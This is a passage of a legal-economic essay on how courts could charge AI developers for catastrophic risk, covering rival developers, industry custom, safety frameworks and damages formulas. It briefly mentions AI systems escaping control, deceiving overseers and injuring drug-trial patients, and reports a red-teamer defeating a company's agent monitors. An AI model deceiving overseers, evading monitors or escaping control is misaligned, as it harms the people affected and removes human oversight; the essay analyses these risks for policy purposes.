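The first developer adds 25 times as much risk as the third, although all three behave in exactly the same way. Once all three are at work, each can claim the smallest figure, because removing any one of them lowers the risk by only 2.88 points, from 89.28 to 86.4 percent. The three increments total 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the whole risk. If a court charged each developer only for its own increment, nobody would pay for the remaining 80.64 points.

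Assigning responsibility by order of arrival would cover the whole 89.28 points, but a court would have to decide who came first, and the answer might depend on whether it used the date a company began research or the date it trained a dangerous model. The court could instead average each developer's contribution over all possible orders, which gives what economists call the Shapley value. Each developer would then be responsible for 29.76 points. This also covers the total, and it gives developers equal shares for the same conduct.

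The effect is this large only because the individual risks are enormous. If three developers each carried an independent 1 percent risk, the total would be 2.97 percent, and the last to arrive would add 0.98 points, almost its full 1 percent. This calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, but the companies use similar technology, so one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. If there were a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would make any of their systems catastrophic, the total risk would be 1 percent however many companies took part, and one company's withdrawal would not reduce it while others continued.

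All these calculations hold the other developers' behavior fixed. But if the third developer's arrival makes the others rush, so that the chance of a safe system falls from 10 to 5 percent, the total risk rises to 94.24 percent and the third developer adds 7.84 percentage points.

### "Someone else would have done it" in court

If each of two acts would have caused a harm by itself at the same time, courts can count both as causes under the rule on multiple sufficient causes in the Restatement (Third) of Torts. In the standard example, two people carelessly start fires, which merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the ordinary test of causation, the owner would recover nothing, because each defendant could point to the other's fire and argue that the house would have burned down anyway.

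Williams and colleagues offer an analogy closer to the AI industry. A worker develops mesothelioma, a cancer, after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause it. No single company could have prevented the disease by protecting the worker, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused it. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every company liable. Under the Restatement, three people who carelessly lean on a parked car and push it off a cliff are also all liable, even if any two would have been strong enough to move it.

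These rules would benefit the victims of an attack if several models each gave the attacker sufficient help. Williams and colleagues also think a company would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable if it had recognized the risk, adopted safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had none. An announcement of the kind OpenAI has promised would give a plaintiff evidence that the company had foreseen the risk.

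The rules are less directly useful for the catastrophe charge because they apply to harm that has occurred. Both fires must actually have reached the house, and a rival that would have released a model but never did has caused nothing. In a near miss, it is usually clear whose system injured the plaintiffs, but the catastrophe being charged for has not happened. The jury has to estimate a probability, and the rule on multiple sufficient causes does not establish what it should assume about rivals. The reason behind the rule still applies, however, because two careless parties should not both escape liability by blaming each other.

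Courts have considered substitution more directly in disputes over fossil fuels. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), environmental groups challenged federal approval of coal leases in Wyoming. The bureau had assumed that rejecting the leases would not affect carbon emissions because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. A federal appeals court found that assumption arbitrary because it lacked adequate evidence and conflicted with basic economics. A smaller supply of cheap coal should raise the price and reduce the amount that power companies burn.

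The Hague Court of Appeal was more receptive to this argument in *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2024). A lower court had ordered Shell to reduce its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, including those from customers burning its products. The appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit emissions but set the order aside. One reason was that Shell could meet a target for its customers' emissions by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers. Other companies would take over that trade, and the emissions would continue. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

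The American case concerned an environmental review and the Dutch one an order about future conduct, so neither was about damages. Their results are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because closing a mine removes coal from the market, while the fuel is still there after a reseller leaves. By that reasoning, a company that trains a new frontier model is more like the mine. One that merely hosts another developer's open-weight model is more like the reseller, because an attacker could get the same model from another host.

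The economics of coal apply only partly to AI. Other mines can replace lost coal only at a higher cost, whereas every attacker who wants an open-weight model can use the same one at almost no extra cost. A court could reasonably accept a higher rate of substitution for AI than for coal, but it should still insist on evidence of substitution, as the court in *WildEarth Guardians* did.

### Which rivals should count

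The best argument for counting rivals is that a charge should reflect what the developer could have changed. If 60 percent of the attacks would have happened anyway, the developer could have prevented only $800 million of expected harm by withholding its model. A $2.0 billion charge might stop a release that would do more good than harm. Anthropic also argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

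A developer that accounts for rivals when it estimates its model's added risk should also account for them when it describes the model's benefits. If most attackers would have used a competitor's model instead, most customers could probably have done so too, and the world would have lost much less without the developer's model. If accounting for rivals reduces harms and benefits by the same proportion, the case for withholding the model stays about as strong as before.

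The case for safeguards weakens more, because the developer must pay their full cost however many attackers would switch to a rival's model. In the running example, moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm if attackers have no alternative model. If more than about 81 percent of them would switch, the upgrade is no longer worth its cost. Above 96 percent, even the $40 million step from the basic regime to the advanced one is not worth its cost. Rival models can therefore lower the standard of reasonable care as well as the charge for falling short of it.

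Suppose that *s* is 97 percent and that two identical companies both use the basic regime. Each creates $2.0 billion of expected harm. If either adopted the comprehensive regime alone, it would spend $190 million to prevent only $54 million of harm, so neither is negligent when a court takes the other's conduct as given. If both adopted it, they would together spend $380 million to prevent $3.6 billion of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

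A company might reply that it cannot control its competitors. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. That word is fair from one company's position, but less so from that of a court that can charge the other companies too. If neither company in the example got a discount for the other's conduct, both would have a strong reason to upgrade, because each would pay $2.0 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one. A discount would remove that reason.

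A court should therefore leave out rivals that could face the same charge, but it has less reason to ignore models that nobody can withdraw. If an equally capable open-weight model was already public when the developer acted, no judgment against anyone would have taken it away from attackers. The court should subtract the misuse that would have continued with that model from the developer's added risk, but not accidents among the developer's own customers or the chance that its own system would escape control. A foreign model that had not yet been released is a harder case, because an American court may have no power over its maker and its release date is a guess. Because the developer is asking for the discount, it should have to prove that the model would have been released, when, and how many attackers would have used it.

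## Prevailing industry practice as the baseline

Competitors' precautions are evidence of what a careful developer would have done, so they matter even if no attacker would have switched to a competitor's model. The industry-practice baseline goes further and uses those precautions as the standard in place of reasonable care. American courts have mostly refused to do that outside medicine.

### How courts use custom

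The leading case is Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, in fair weather, and two of the barges later sank in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts by radio, and four other tows had taken shelter. The tugs' masters missed the forecasts because the only radios on board were the masters' personal sets, which did not work.

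In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one company in the trade did. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonably prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so imperative that omitting them is inexcusable even when everyone does it. An adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable, so the court held the tugs liable.

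Hand also thought there was no real custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not. When some people in a trade think a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". The trial judge had reached the same result, but after finding that radio use was almost universal among coastal tugs, according to CaseBriefsCo's *The T.J. Hooper*. One judge was probably counting tugs that had a radio on board, and the other was counting companies that supplied one.

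Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, too, custom is only evidence of due care. The Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook, explains that complying with custom confirms that the defendant "behaved in an ordinary way". A plaintiff can also use custom, by pointing out that the defendant did less than everyone else.

*Ludman vs. Davenport Assumption High School* (Wiggins, 2017) shows how evidence of prevailing practice can matter at trial. A foul ball came through a gap in the fence of the visitors' dugout and fractured a baseball player's skull. The player relied on written standards, which recommended fencing the whole opening and placing the dugout 60 feet from the foul line, not 30. The school wanted to show the jury photographs of dugouts at nine other schools in its conference. The trial judge excluded the photographs, and the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial partly for that reason.

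The Iowa court also described limits on evidence of custom. Witnesses must know the custom as a fact, not merely have an opinion about it. The custom must cover the same kind of conduct, so the way engineers design bridges on public highways proves little about a bridge on a private road. Courts also exclude customs that are plainly careless. In an earlier Iowa case about spoiled molasses, evidence that others dumped theirs wherever was convenient showed only that nobody was taking precautions.

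### The medical exception

For most of the twentieth century, legal scholars agreed that doctors set their own standard of care. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives two traditional reasons for this: jurors lack the knowledge to condemn a treatment that practicing doctors widely use, and doctors can be trusted to put their patients' interests above their own income. The Arizona Supreme Court used the second reason to explain why doctors may set their own standard but automotive engineers may not.

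The first reason applies well to AI, because jurors are no better at judging a test for deceptive behavior than at judging a surgical technique. This is part of the appeal of the professional standard that Sharma and Choi have suggested for AI developers. The second reason applies badly because AI developers, like car engineers, work for companies that gain from selling a product sooner and spending less on safety. A doctor also owes loyalty to the patient who may be injured, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer.

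Even in medicine, the exception is weakening. By 2000, roughly 40 percent of states had adopted reasonable-care language, and Peters cites later research that found similar wording in most states' model jury instructions. Peters argues that medicine is now a big business, with many of the conflicts of interest it was assumed not to have under the old rule. Relying on custom also protects outdated treatments. Cancer surgeons were so sure of the radical mastectomy that they prevented clinical trials for decades, while thousands of women underwent a worthless operation.

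In 2024, the American Law Institute, the organization of lawyers and judges that writes the Restatements, adopted a new standard for medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that similar practitioners regard as competent, but lets juries override custom in some cases. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

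Under the new standard, the baseline for AI would be what qualified specialists regard as competent instead of what companies do. The two could differ greatly if many specialists share the fears of the employees who think their companies' unreleased models are too unsafe.

### Turning practice into a number

A jury deciding only whether a developer was careless can treat industry custom as one factor among many, but to use custom as the baseline for a catastrophe charge, it needs a single figure for the risk under "industry practice".

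Suppose the developer in the running example has five rivals with similar models. One uses the comprehensive regime, one uses the advanced regime, two use the basic regime and one has no regime. The developer uses the basic regime, which leaves a 1 percent risk of a $200 billion catastrophe.

| Meaning of "industry practice" | Risk in the baseline world | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| The most careful rival | 0.1% | $1.8 billion |
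| The average, leaving out the rival with no regime | 0.65% | $700 million |
| The average of all five | 0.92% | $160 million |
| What most rivals do | 1% | $0 |
| The least careful rival | 2% | −$2.0 billion |

The fourth row is closest to the legal meaning of custom. The Iowa court quotes law professor Kenneth Abraham, who reads the cases as assuming that a practice counts as a custom only if at least a majority follow it. Four of the five rivals use at least the basic regime, but only two do more, so the developer owes nothing.

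Hand's remark about tugs that had radios supports using the first row. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that also supports it, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An average is harder to defend because no company operates at a risk of 0.92 percent.

Leaving out one company more than quadruples the increment measured against the average. Courts already exclude plainly careless customs, which is a good reason to leave out a company with no safety regime. But the parties would fight over the decision because it would have a large effect in an industry this small. They could also dispute whether a company that adapts open models, or one based in China, is in the same business as a company that trains the largest models.

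A court would also have to decide whether to judge industry practice by what companies publish or by what they do. In the baseball case, the player's evidence was the written standards, and the school's was photographs of actual dugouts. For frontier AI, most of the available evidence is written.

### What AI companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one.

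| Element of the policy | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards) | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

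Every element appears in more than half of the policies, so each could qualify as a custom. But the count leaves out companies with no policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six that promised one around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and had not published it. If those six count as part of the industry and none of them uses capability thresholds, only nine of the 18 companies use them, which is not a majority.

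In the same assessment, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each of the twelve policies from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent overall, OpenAI 33, G42 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

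| Area | Median company | Best company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that adopts the best provision any competitor has for each criterion. (SaferAI's detailed results give this company an overall score of 51 percent, apparently because they use OpenAI's 28 percent for analysis instead of the combined 39.) A court that applied Hand's remark to each safeguard separately would end up using this company as its standard. A plaintiff could point to G42's risk committee, NVIDIA's safety drills and Anthropic's fixed testing schedule, and argue that every company without them is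 too lax.

That is reasonable when the plaintiff names one missing precaution, since a competitor's use of it suggests that it is practical. But a baseline that combines every precaution used by some competitor is stricter than any real company's practice. A court should include only the precautions that, taken together, would have been worth their cost to this developer.

Whether a custom exists also depends on how specifically a court describes it. METR finds that nine of the twelve policies address when or how often to test models, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less when SaferAI looked for a commitment to test at regular intervals. The same twelve companies therefore have a custom of testing models but not of testing them on a fixed schedule. On some points there is no custom to follow. Nine companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, seven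 scored zero for internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores are not probabilities, and a policy that scores 34 percent does not remove 34 percent of the risk. An expert would still have to estimate how much safer the developer's model would have been under a competitor's policy.

### What AI companies do

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its policy promises. For example, xAI's draft policy promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Judging companies by conduct instead of policy can therefore change which one looks more careful. SaferAI rates Meta's policy slightly above Google DeepMind's because Meta's is more explicit, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of company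 practice, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a four-point scale, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index combines technical risk assessment with governance, transparency and documented harms, so a high grade does not mean that a particular model is safe.

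Direct inspection is rarer but more useful to a court. In March 2026, a METR staff member reported spending three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and described several new vulnerabilities. A policy that promised monitoring would not have revealed them. But a court would need similar inspections at several companies before it could say how good monitoring normally is.

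Industry practice is also changing quickly, so a jury that deferred to custom would often be deferring to practices that are only a year or two old and still experimental. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and warns that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management.

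### When the law requires a written policy

Several new laws require companies to put their practices in writing. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk. According to SaferAI's researchers, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety policies. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

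These documents make it easier to prove what a developer and its competitors said they would do. They could also give a plaintiff a stronger argument than industry custom. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a defendant who breaks a statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident the defendant caused and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to. Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, a plaintiff could argue that breaking one is negligence in itself.

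It can be hard to show that the statute aims to prevent the accident that happened. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal statute required some ships to carry radio transmitters, but Hand did not rely on it because transmitters are for calling for help, not for hearing forecasts. If a developer merely failed to publish its framework, a court could likewise find the statute irrelevant to an injury that publication would not have prevented. A developer that skipped a monitor its framework had promised would have a weaker defense, but it could still argue that a law about catastrophic risk was not meant to protect 100 people in a drug trial. It could also claim an excuse if it had taken reasonable care to comply.

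Complying with a framework is a weak defense because SB 53 lists topics that the framework must cover but largely lets the developer decide how strict its safeguards will be. A developer could comply fully by promising little and keeping that promise. In ordinary negligence cases, a New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource treats compliance with government rules, like compliance with industry custom, as evidence of care that is not conclusive.

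*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards may already carry legal weight, because American courts look for reasonable practice, not just common practice. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A plaintiff could use such a standard to show what care was available even if few companies followed it.

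The 2024 Restatement would let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed certain practice guidelines. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that patients could not use the same guidelines to prove negligence. An AI rule with the same asymmetry would let a developer reduce its increment to zero by following a published standard, but would not let a plaintiff use the standard to raise the increment when the developer ignored it.

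If courts enforce specific promises, companies have a reason to make vague ones. SaferAI finds that companies already use phrases such as "may consider" when describing important decisions, including whether to pause development. If published promises set the industry baseline, each company that weakened its promises would also slightly reduce what its competitors might owe.

### The developer's own earlier practice

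Using a developer's own past safeguards as the baseline avoids having to decide which companies are comparable. Those safeguards also show that the developer could take the precautions, at a cost it was once willing to bear. In one respect, weakening a safeguard is worse for the developer than never having had it, because, as Williams and colleagues argue, the earlier safeguard shows that the developer knew about the risk.

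The comparison should be with the new model under the old safeguards, not with the old model. Suppose the developer's previous model had the advanced regime and carried a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe. Its new model is more capable and would carry a 0.5 percent risk under the same regime, but the developer switches to the basic regime, which raises the risk to 1 percent. Compared with the previous model, the increment is $1.6 billion, but $600 million of that comes from the new model's greater capability and only $1.0 billion from weakening the safeguards.

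A plan can serve as a baseline, just as past practice can. If the Raines are right that OpenAI cut its planned testing short, the original testing schedule already provides one.

A developer might drop a filter for good reasons, such as that it blocked legitimate research and stopped no attacks, or that a newer monitor does the job better. SaferAI's researchers note that when companies revise policies without explaining the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from weaker commitments. The developer knows why it made the change, so a court could reasonably ask it for the test results and cost estimates it relied on.

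Treating past practice as binding would also penalize companies for having used better safeguards. In the example, the developer would owe $1.0 billion for dropping to the basic regime, while a rival that had never used anything better would owe nothing for the same conduct. This would discourage companies from trying expensive safeguards that they might later want to remove. A court can avoid this by using the developer's experience as evidence about reasonable care for everyone. If one company could afford the advanced regime, its rivals probably could too.

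### For and against deferring to custom

The best argument for custom is that the alternatives are so hard for courts to apply. To use the Hand formula, a jury must understand safeguards that specialists are still debating and put a value on each. Solomon doubts that juries are especially good at identifying social norms and proposes that courts presumptively defer to statutes, regulations, custom and the market. The legal scholar Richard Epstein likewise defends custom across much of tort and contract law in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*. Custom also makes the law more predictable, because a developer can compare its safeguards with its competitors' before a release but can only guess what a jury will think reasonable. Following custom may also help protect a developer from punitive damages, though that is a separate question from the size of the increment.

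These advantages are smaller for a catastrophe charge. A court that knows exactly what competitors do still has to estimate the risk their safeguards would have left. Predictability also depends on developers knowing one another's practices, many of which are secret.

Deferring to industry practice makes most sense when the people at risk can bargain over safety. A business that buys access to a model can demand better security or go elsewhere, so the usual terms may reflect what security is worth to it. People who would die in an engineered pandemic have no such influence over the developer, and nothing pushes industry practice toward the level of care they would want.

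Custom can also discourage better safeguards. Parchomovsky (2008), in *Torts and innovation*, argues that courts' reliance on custom penalizes innovators and favors those who copy conventional technology. A developer that replaced a standard filter with an untested but promising monitor would lose the protection of custom if the monitor failed, while competitors could keep the inferior filter and avoid liability.

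The most serious objection is that if every developer is equally careless, each one's increment is zero. Suppose the developer and all five rivals used the basic regime and none of their risks overlapped. Each would create $1.8 billion of expected harm that the comprehensive regime would have prevented, for a total of $10.8 billion, yet none would owe anything. This could happen without collusion if each developer simply followed the others' practice.

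The Restatement's rule avoids this by keeping reasonable care as the baseline and using custom only as evidence of what care was reasonable. That evidence should usually count for more when it favors the plaintiff. If one rival uses the comprehensive regime for $200 million, the developer can't easily argue that it was impractical. But when no rival uses it, the reason may be that the regime is impractical or that the whole industry is saving money at other people's risk. The developer should therefore have to explain what was wrong with the regime, beyond showing that no rival used it.

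## What a court would charge for the increment

A court that has chosen a baseline still has to convert the increment into an award. Courts normally award money for injuries rather than for risk alone, and the injured person must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. Depending on the rules of proof, the same increment can lead to a larger award or to none.

### When the harm has already happened

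Economists' models of negligence long assumed that a careless defendant would pay for every accident that followed, including those that proper care would not have prevented. Kahan (1989) pointed out this mistake in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, retells Kahan's example of a stadium with a 9-foot fence that should have been 10 feet high. The owner pays only for harm from balls that leave the field at a height between 9 and 10 feet.

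Suppose that the developer in the running example could pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, and that a court could tell which catastrophes the comprehensive regime would have prevented. The developer would not pay for the residual risk, so its expected liability would be $1.8 billion instead of $2.0 billion. Kahan's general result is that if a careless defendant pays only for harm that care would have prevented, its expected liability equals the increment over reasonable care. Juries don't have to calculate that increment, because the causation requirement excludes liability for each accident that reasonable care would not have prevented.

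The same requirement removes the sudden jump in liability when a defendant falls just short of due care. If the developer's safeguards left a risk of 0.11 percent instead of 0.10 percent, its expected liability would be $20 million, compared with $220 million under the older models. Ben-Shahar points out that a gradual increase gives defendants much less reason to take excessive care to protect themselves against an unpredictable court.

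Economists could overlook the point because both rules would lead to the same behavior if courts made no mistakes. Taking due care would cost less than paying damages under either rule. Tabbach, in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, finds that this remains true when people also choose how much of an activity to carry out. The causation requirement affects behavior only when the legal system works imperfectly, which is the realistic assumption for lawsuits about AI.

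An increment and a finding of causation can still differ, because the increment measures whether the conduct made harm more likely, while courts usually start by asking whether this particular harm would have happened without it. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At the proper speed, the car would not have been under the tree. But speeding does not make a falling tree more likely to hit a streetcar, and the court did not treat the speeding as a legal cause. A developer that broke a promise by releasing a model one week early, with no loss of safety, would be in a similar position if an accident happened during that week.

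### The probability of causation

The height of a ball shows whether a taller fence would have stopped it. After an AI catastrophe there may be no comparable evidence, and the court may know only the odds. The probability of causation is the chance that a harm which occurred would not have occurred had the defendant taken the precaution. If *p* is the risk under the defendant's actual conduct and *q* the risk with the precaution, and the precaution creates no new dangers, it equals

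(*p* − *q*) / *p*.

This gives the 90 percent already found for the comprehensive regime and the 50 percent for the advanced one. In the variant, it gives (1 − 0.8)/1, or 20 percent.

Under the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule, a plaintiff recovers the full loss if the probability that the defendant caused it is above 50 percent, and nothing otherwise. Under proportional liability, the defendant would pay the loss multiplied by that probability. The table applies both rules to a $200 billion catastrophe. Expected liability is the award multiplied by the 1 percent chance that the catastrophe happens.

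| Untaken precaution | Probability of causation | Award if more likely than not | Expected liability | Proportional award | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive regime | 90% | $200 billion | $2.0 billion | $180 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Advanced regime | 50% | $0 | $0 | $100 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Best regime in the variant | 20% | $0 | $0 | $40 billion | $0.4 billion |

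Proportional liability reproduces the increment in every row, but the ordinary rule never does. Under the ordinary rule, the careless developer pays for the whole risk above 50 percent, as if the baseline were no deployment, and pays nothing at 50 percent or below, as if it had been careful. Kahan's result therefore holds only if courts can sort individual accidents by their cause or are willing to award a fraction of the damages.

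The rule fails worst when the same kind of case recurs. Ben-Shahar reports the term "recurring misses" for defendants whose probability of causation is always below the threshold, so they never pay, however many people they injure. In the variant, a developer could let its risk rise from 0.8 to 1.6 percent before carelessness became the more likely explanation for a catastrophe. That increase would add $1.6 billion of expected harm, and the developer would not be liable for it unless evidence from the accident itself pointed to the missing safeguards.

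### For and against proportional awards

American courts have sometimes held a defendant liable for a fraction of a plaintiff's loss. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about the drug DES, the plaintiff could not prove which manufacturer had made the pills that caused the injury. The California court made each manufacturer liable in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 40 percent of the market would pay 40 percent of every victim's loss, which comes to about the same total as paying in full for the injuries it caused.

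*Sindell* dealt with uncertainty about who caused an injury, not about whether care would have prevented it. A cyberattack could raise both questions if nobody knew which open-weight model the attacker had used. When the model is unknown, dividing liability by market share works less well than it did for DES, because it weakens the reward for safety. If a developer with 40 percent of the market prevented $100 million of harm, it would save only $40 million, and its competitors would save the rest.

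One argument for the ordinary rule is that it produces a smaller expected error. In an example that Ben-Shahar takes from the legal scholar David Kaye, there is a 40 percent chance that the defendant caused a $100 loss. Under the ordinary rule the court awards nothing, so the defendant underpays by $100 in 40 percent of cases, for an expected error of $40. Under proportional liability the court awards $40, so the defendant underpays by $60 in 40 percent of cases and overpays by $40 in the other 60 percent, for an expected error of $48. The ordinary rule also costs less to run. Proportional liability would bring more cases and more defendants into court, and juries would have to find an exact probability instead of deciding only whether it was above 50 percent.

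Kaye's calculation counts only mistakes made after the accident. Shavell's argument for proportional liability, which Ben-Shahar also describes, starts from the defendant's decision before it. A developer deciding on safeguards cares about the total damages it expects to pay, and these match the harm from its carelessness only under proportional liability. Because deterrence is the main purpose of charging for catastrophic risk, Shavell's argument should carry more weight here.

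The liability rule also affects who has reason to gather evidence. An all-or-nothing rule gives plaintiffs a strong reason to investigate, because they recover nothing without proof, but an AI developer usually holds the logs and test results. A developer that expects to win because the probability of causation is only 20 percent has no reason to find out more, whereas one facing a proportional award would gain by proving that its safeguards made no difference. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein would go further and hold liable whoever could best have prevented the uncertainty, so a developer that kept no logs would be liable partly for that failure.

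Courts more often deal with uncertainty by accepting weaker proof and then awarding full damages. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard. Nobody had seen the sailor for more than five hours when the crew noticed he was missing, so a search might well have failed, but the shipowner had to pay in full. Many courts also presume that a consumer would have followed a warning if the manufacturer had provided one. If a court were equally generous to plaintiffs in the variant, the developer's expected liability would be $2.0 billion, five times the harm its carelessness added.

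Shavell's 2024 article proposes something similar as a general rule. A careless party would be liable if the harm would not have happened without its activity, even if care would not have prevented it. A speeding driver would pay for any accident that staying at home would have prevented. Like a charge measured against no deployment, this rule gives people who often escape liability a stronger reason to take care, but their liability no longer matches the increment over reasonable care.

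### From harm to risk

After a near miss, there is no catastrophe to trace to a cause, so a court can charge only for the risk. Ben-Shahar describes proposals to pay everyone exposed to a danger their own expected loss. If the catastrophe in the running example would strike Americans at random, the whole $2.0 billion would come to about $6 per person. Few people would sue for $6, and processing hundreds of millions of claims could cost more than the claims were worth.

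Weil's proposal avoids this problem by letting the victims of the near miss collect on everyone's behalf. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the full formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*).

- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, which is the increment once a court has chosen a baseline.
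- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total payable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.
- *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
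- *EA* is the average of that elasticity across all the payable harms.

If every injury has the same elasticity, the last fraction is 1, and a plaintiff with $2 million of the $100 million in total payable harm receives 2 percent of *N*.

| What the court charges for | *N* | Punitive award | Ratio to compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole risk (no deployment) | $2.0 billion | $40 million | 20 to 1 |
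| The shortfall from the comprehensive regime | $1.8 billion | $36 million | 18 to 1 |
| The shortfall from the advanced regime | $1.0 billion | $20 million | 10 to 1 |
| The shortfall from the best regime in the variant | $0.4 billion | $8 million | 4 to 1 |
| One precaution that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% | $0.2 billion | $4 million | 2 to 1 |

In the last row, the developer failed to take a precaution that would have spared this plaintiff but done little about the larger danger. Suppose the precaution was a rule that a human must confirm each patient's consent when an AI system runs a drug trial. The rule would have prevented the injuries in Weil's example, but it would not have reduced a system's tendency to deceive its overseers. The precaution removes 0.1 percent of $200 billion, or $200 million, and the plaintiff's share is $4 million.

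The elasticities do not make this reduction automatically, even though they concern precautions, because *N* covers all of the defendant's conduct and the elasticities only divide *N* among the plaintiffs. Here the precaution would have eliminated the injury but only a tenth of the catastrophic risk, so *EP* is 0.1. If the other injuries have equally weak links to the catastrophe, *EA* is also 0.1. The two cancel, and the plaintiff still receives $40 million when the baseline is no deployment.

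If the links differ, some plaintiffs receive more and others less. Suppose half of the $100 million in harm has an elasticity of 1 and the other half 0.2, for an average of 0.6. A plaintiff with $2 million of harm would receive about $67 million in the first group and $13 million in the second, and the total for all plaintiffs would still be $2.0 billion.

In a comment below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also describes the idea in a way that would reduce the total. Under that description, punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the payable harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Multiplying by *EP* alone, instead of by *EP*/*EA*, would apply that limit. The plaintiff in the last row would then receive 0.1 × $40 million, or $4 million, the same as charging for the missing precaution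 alone. Weil's formula and description therefore lead to different baselines, and a court or legislature that adopted the proposal would have to choose between them.

Weil wants elasticity to count heavily because a developer might otherwise concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. The formula partly protects against this. If a developer prevented half of the payable harm but none of the catastrophic risk, *CT* would fall to $50 million and each remaining plaintiff's award would double. But a developer that prevented every payable accident would owe nothing, however dangerous its model remained.

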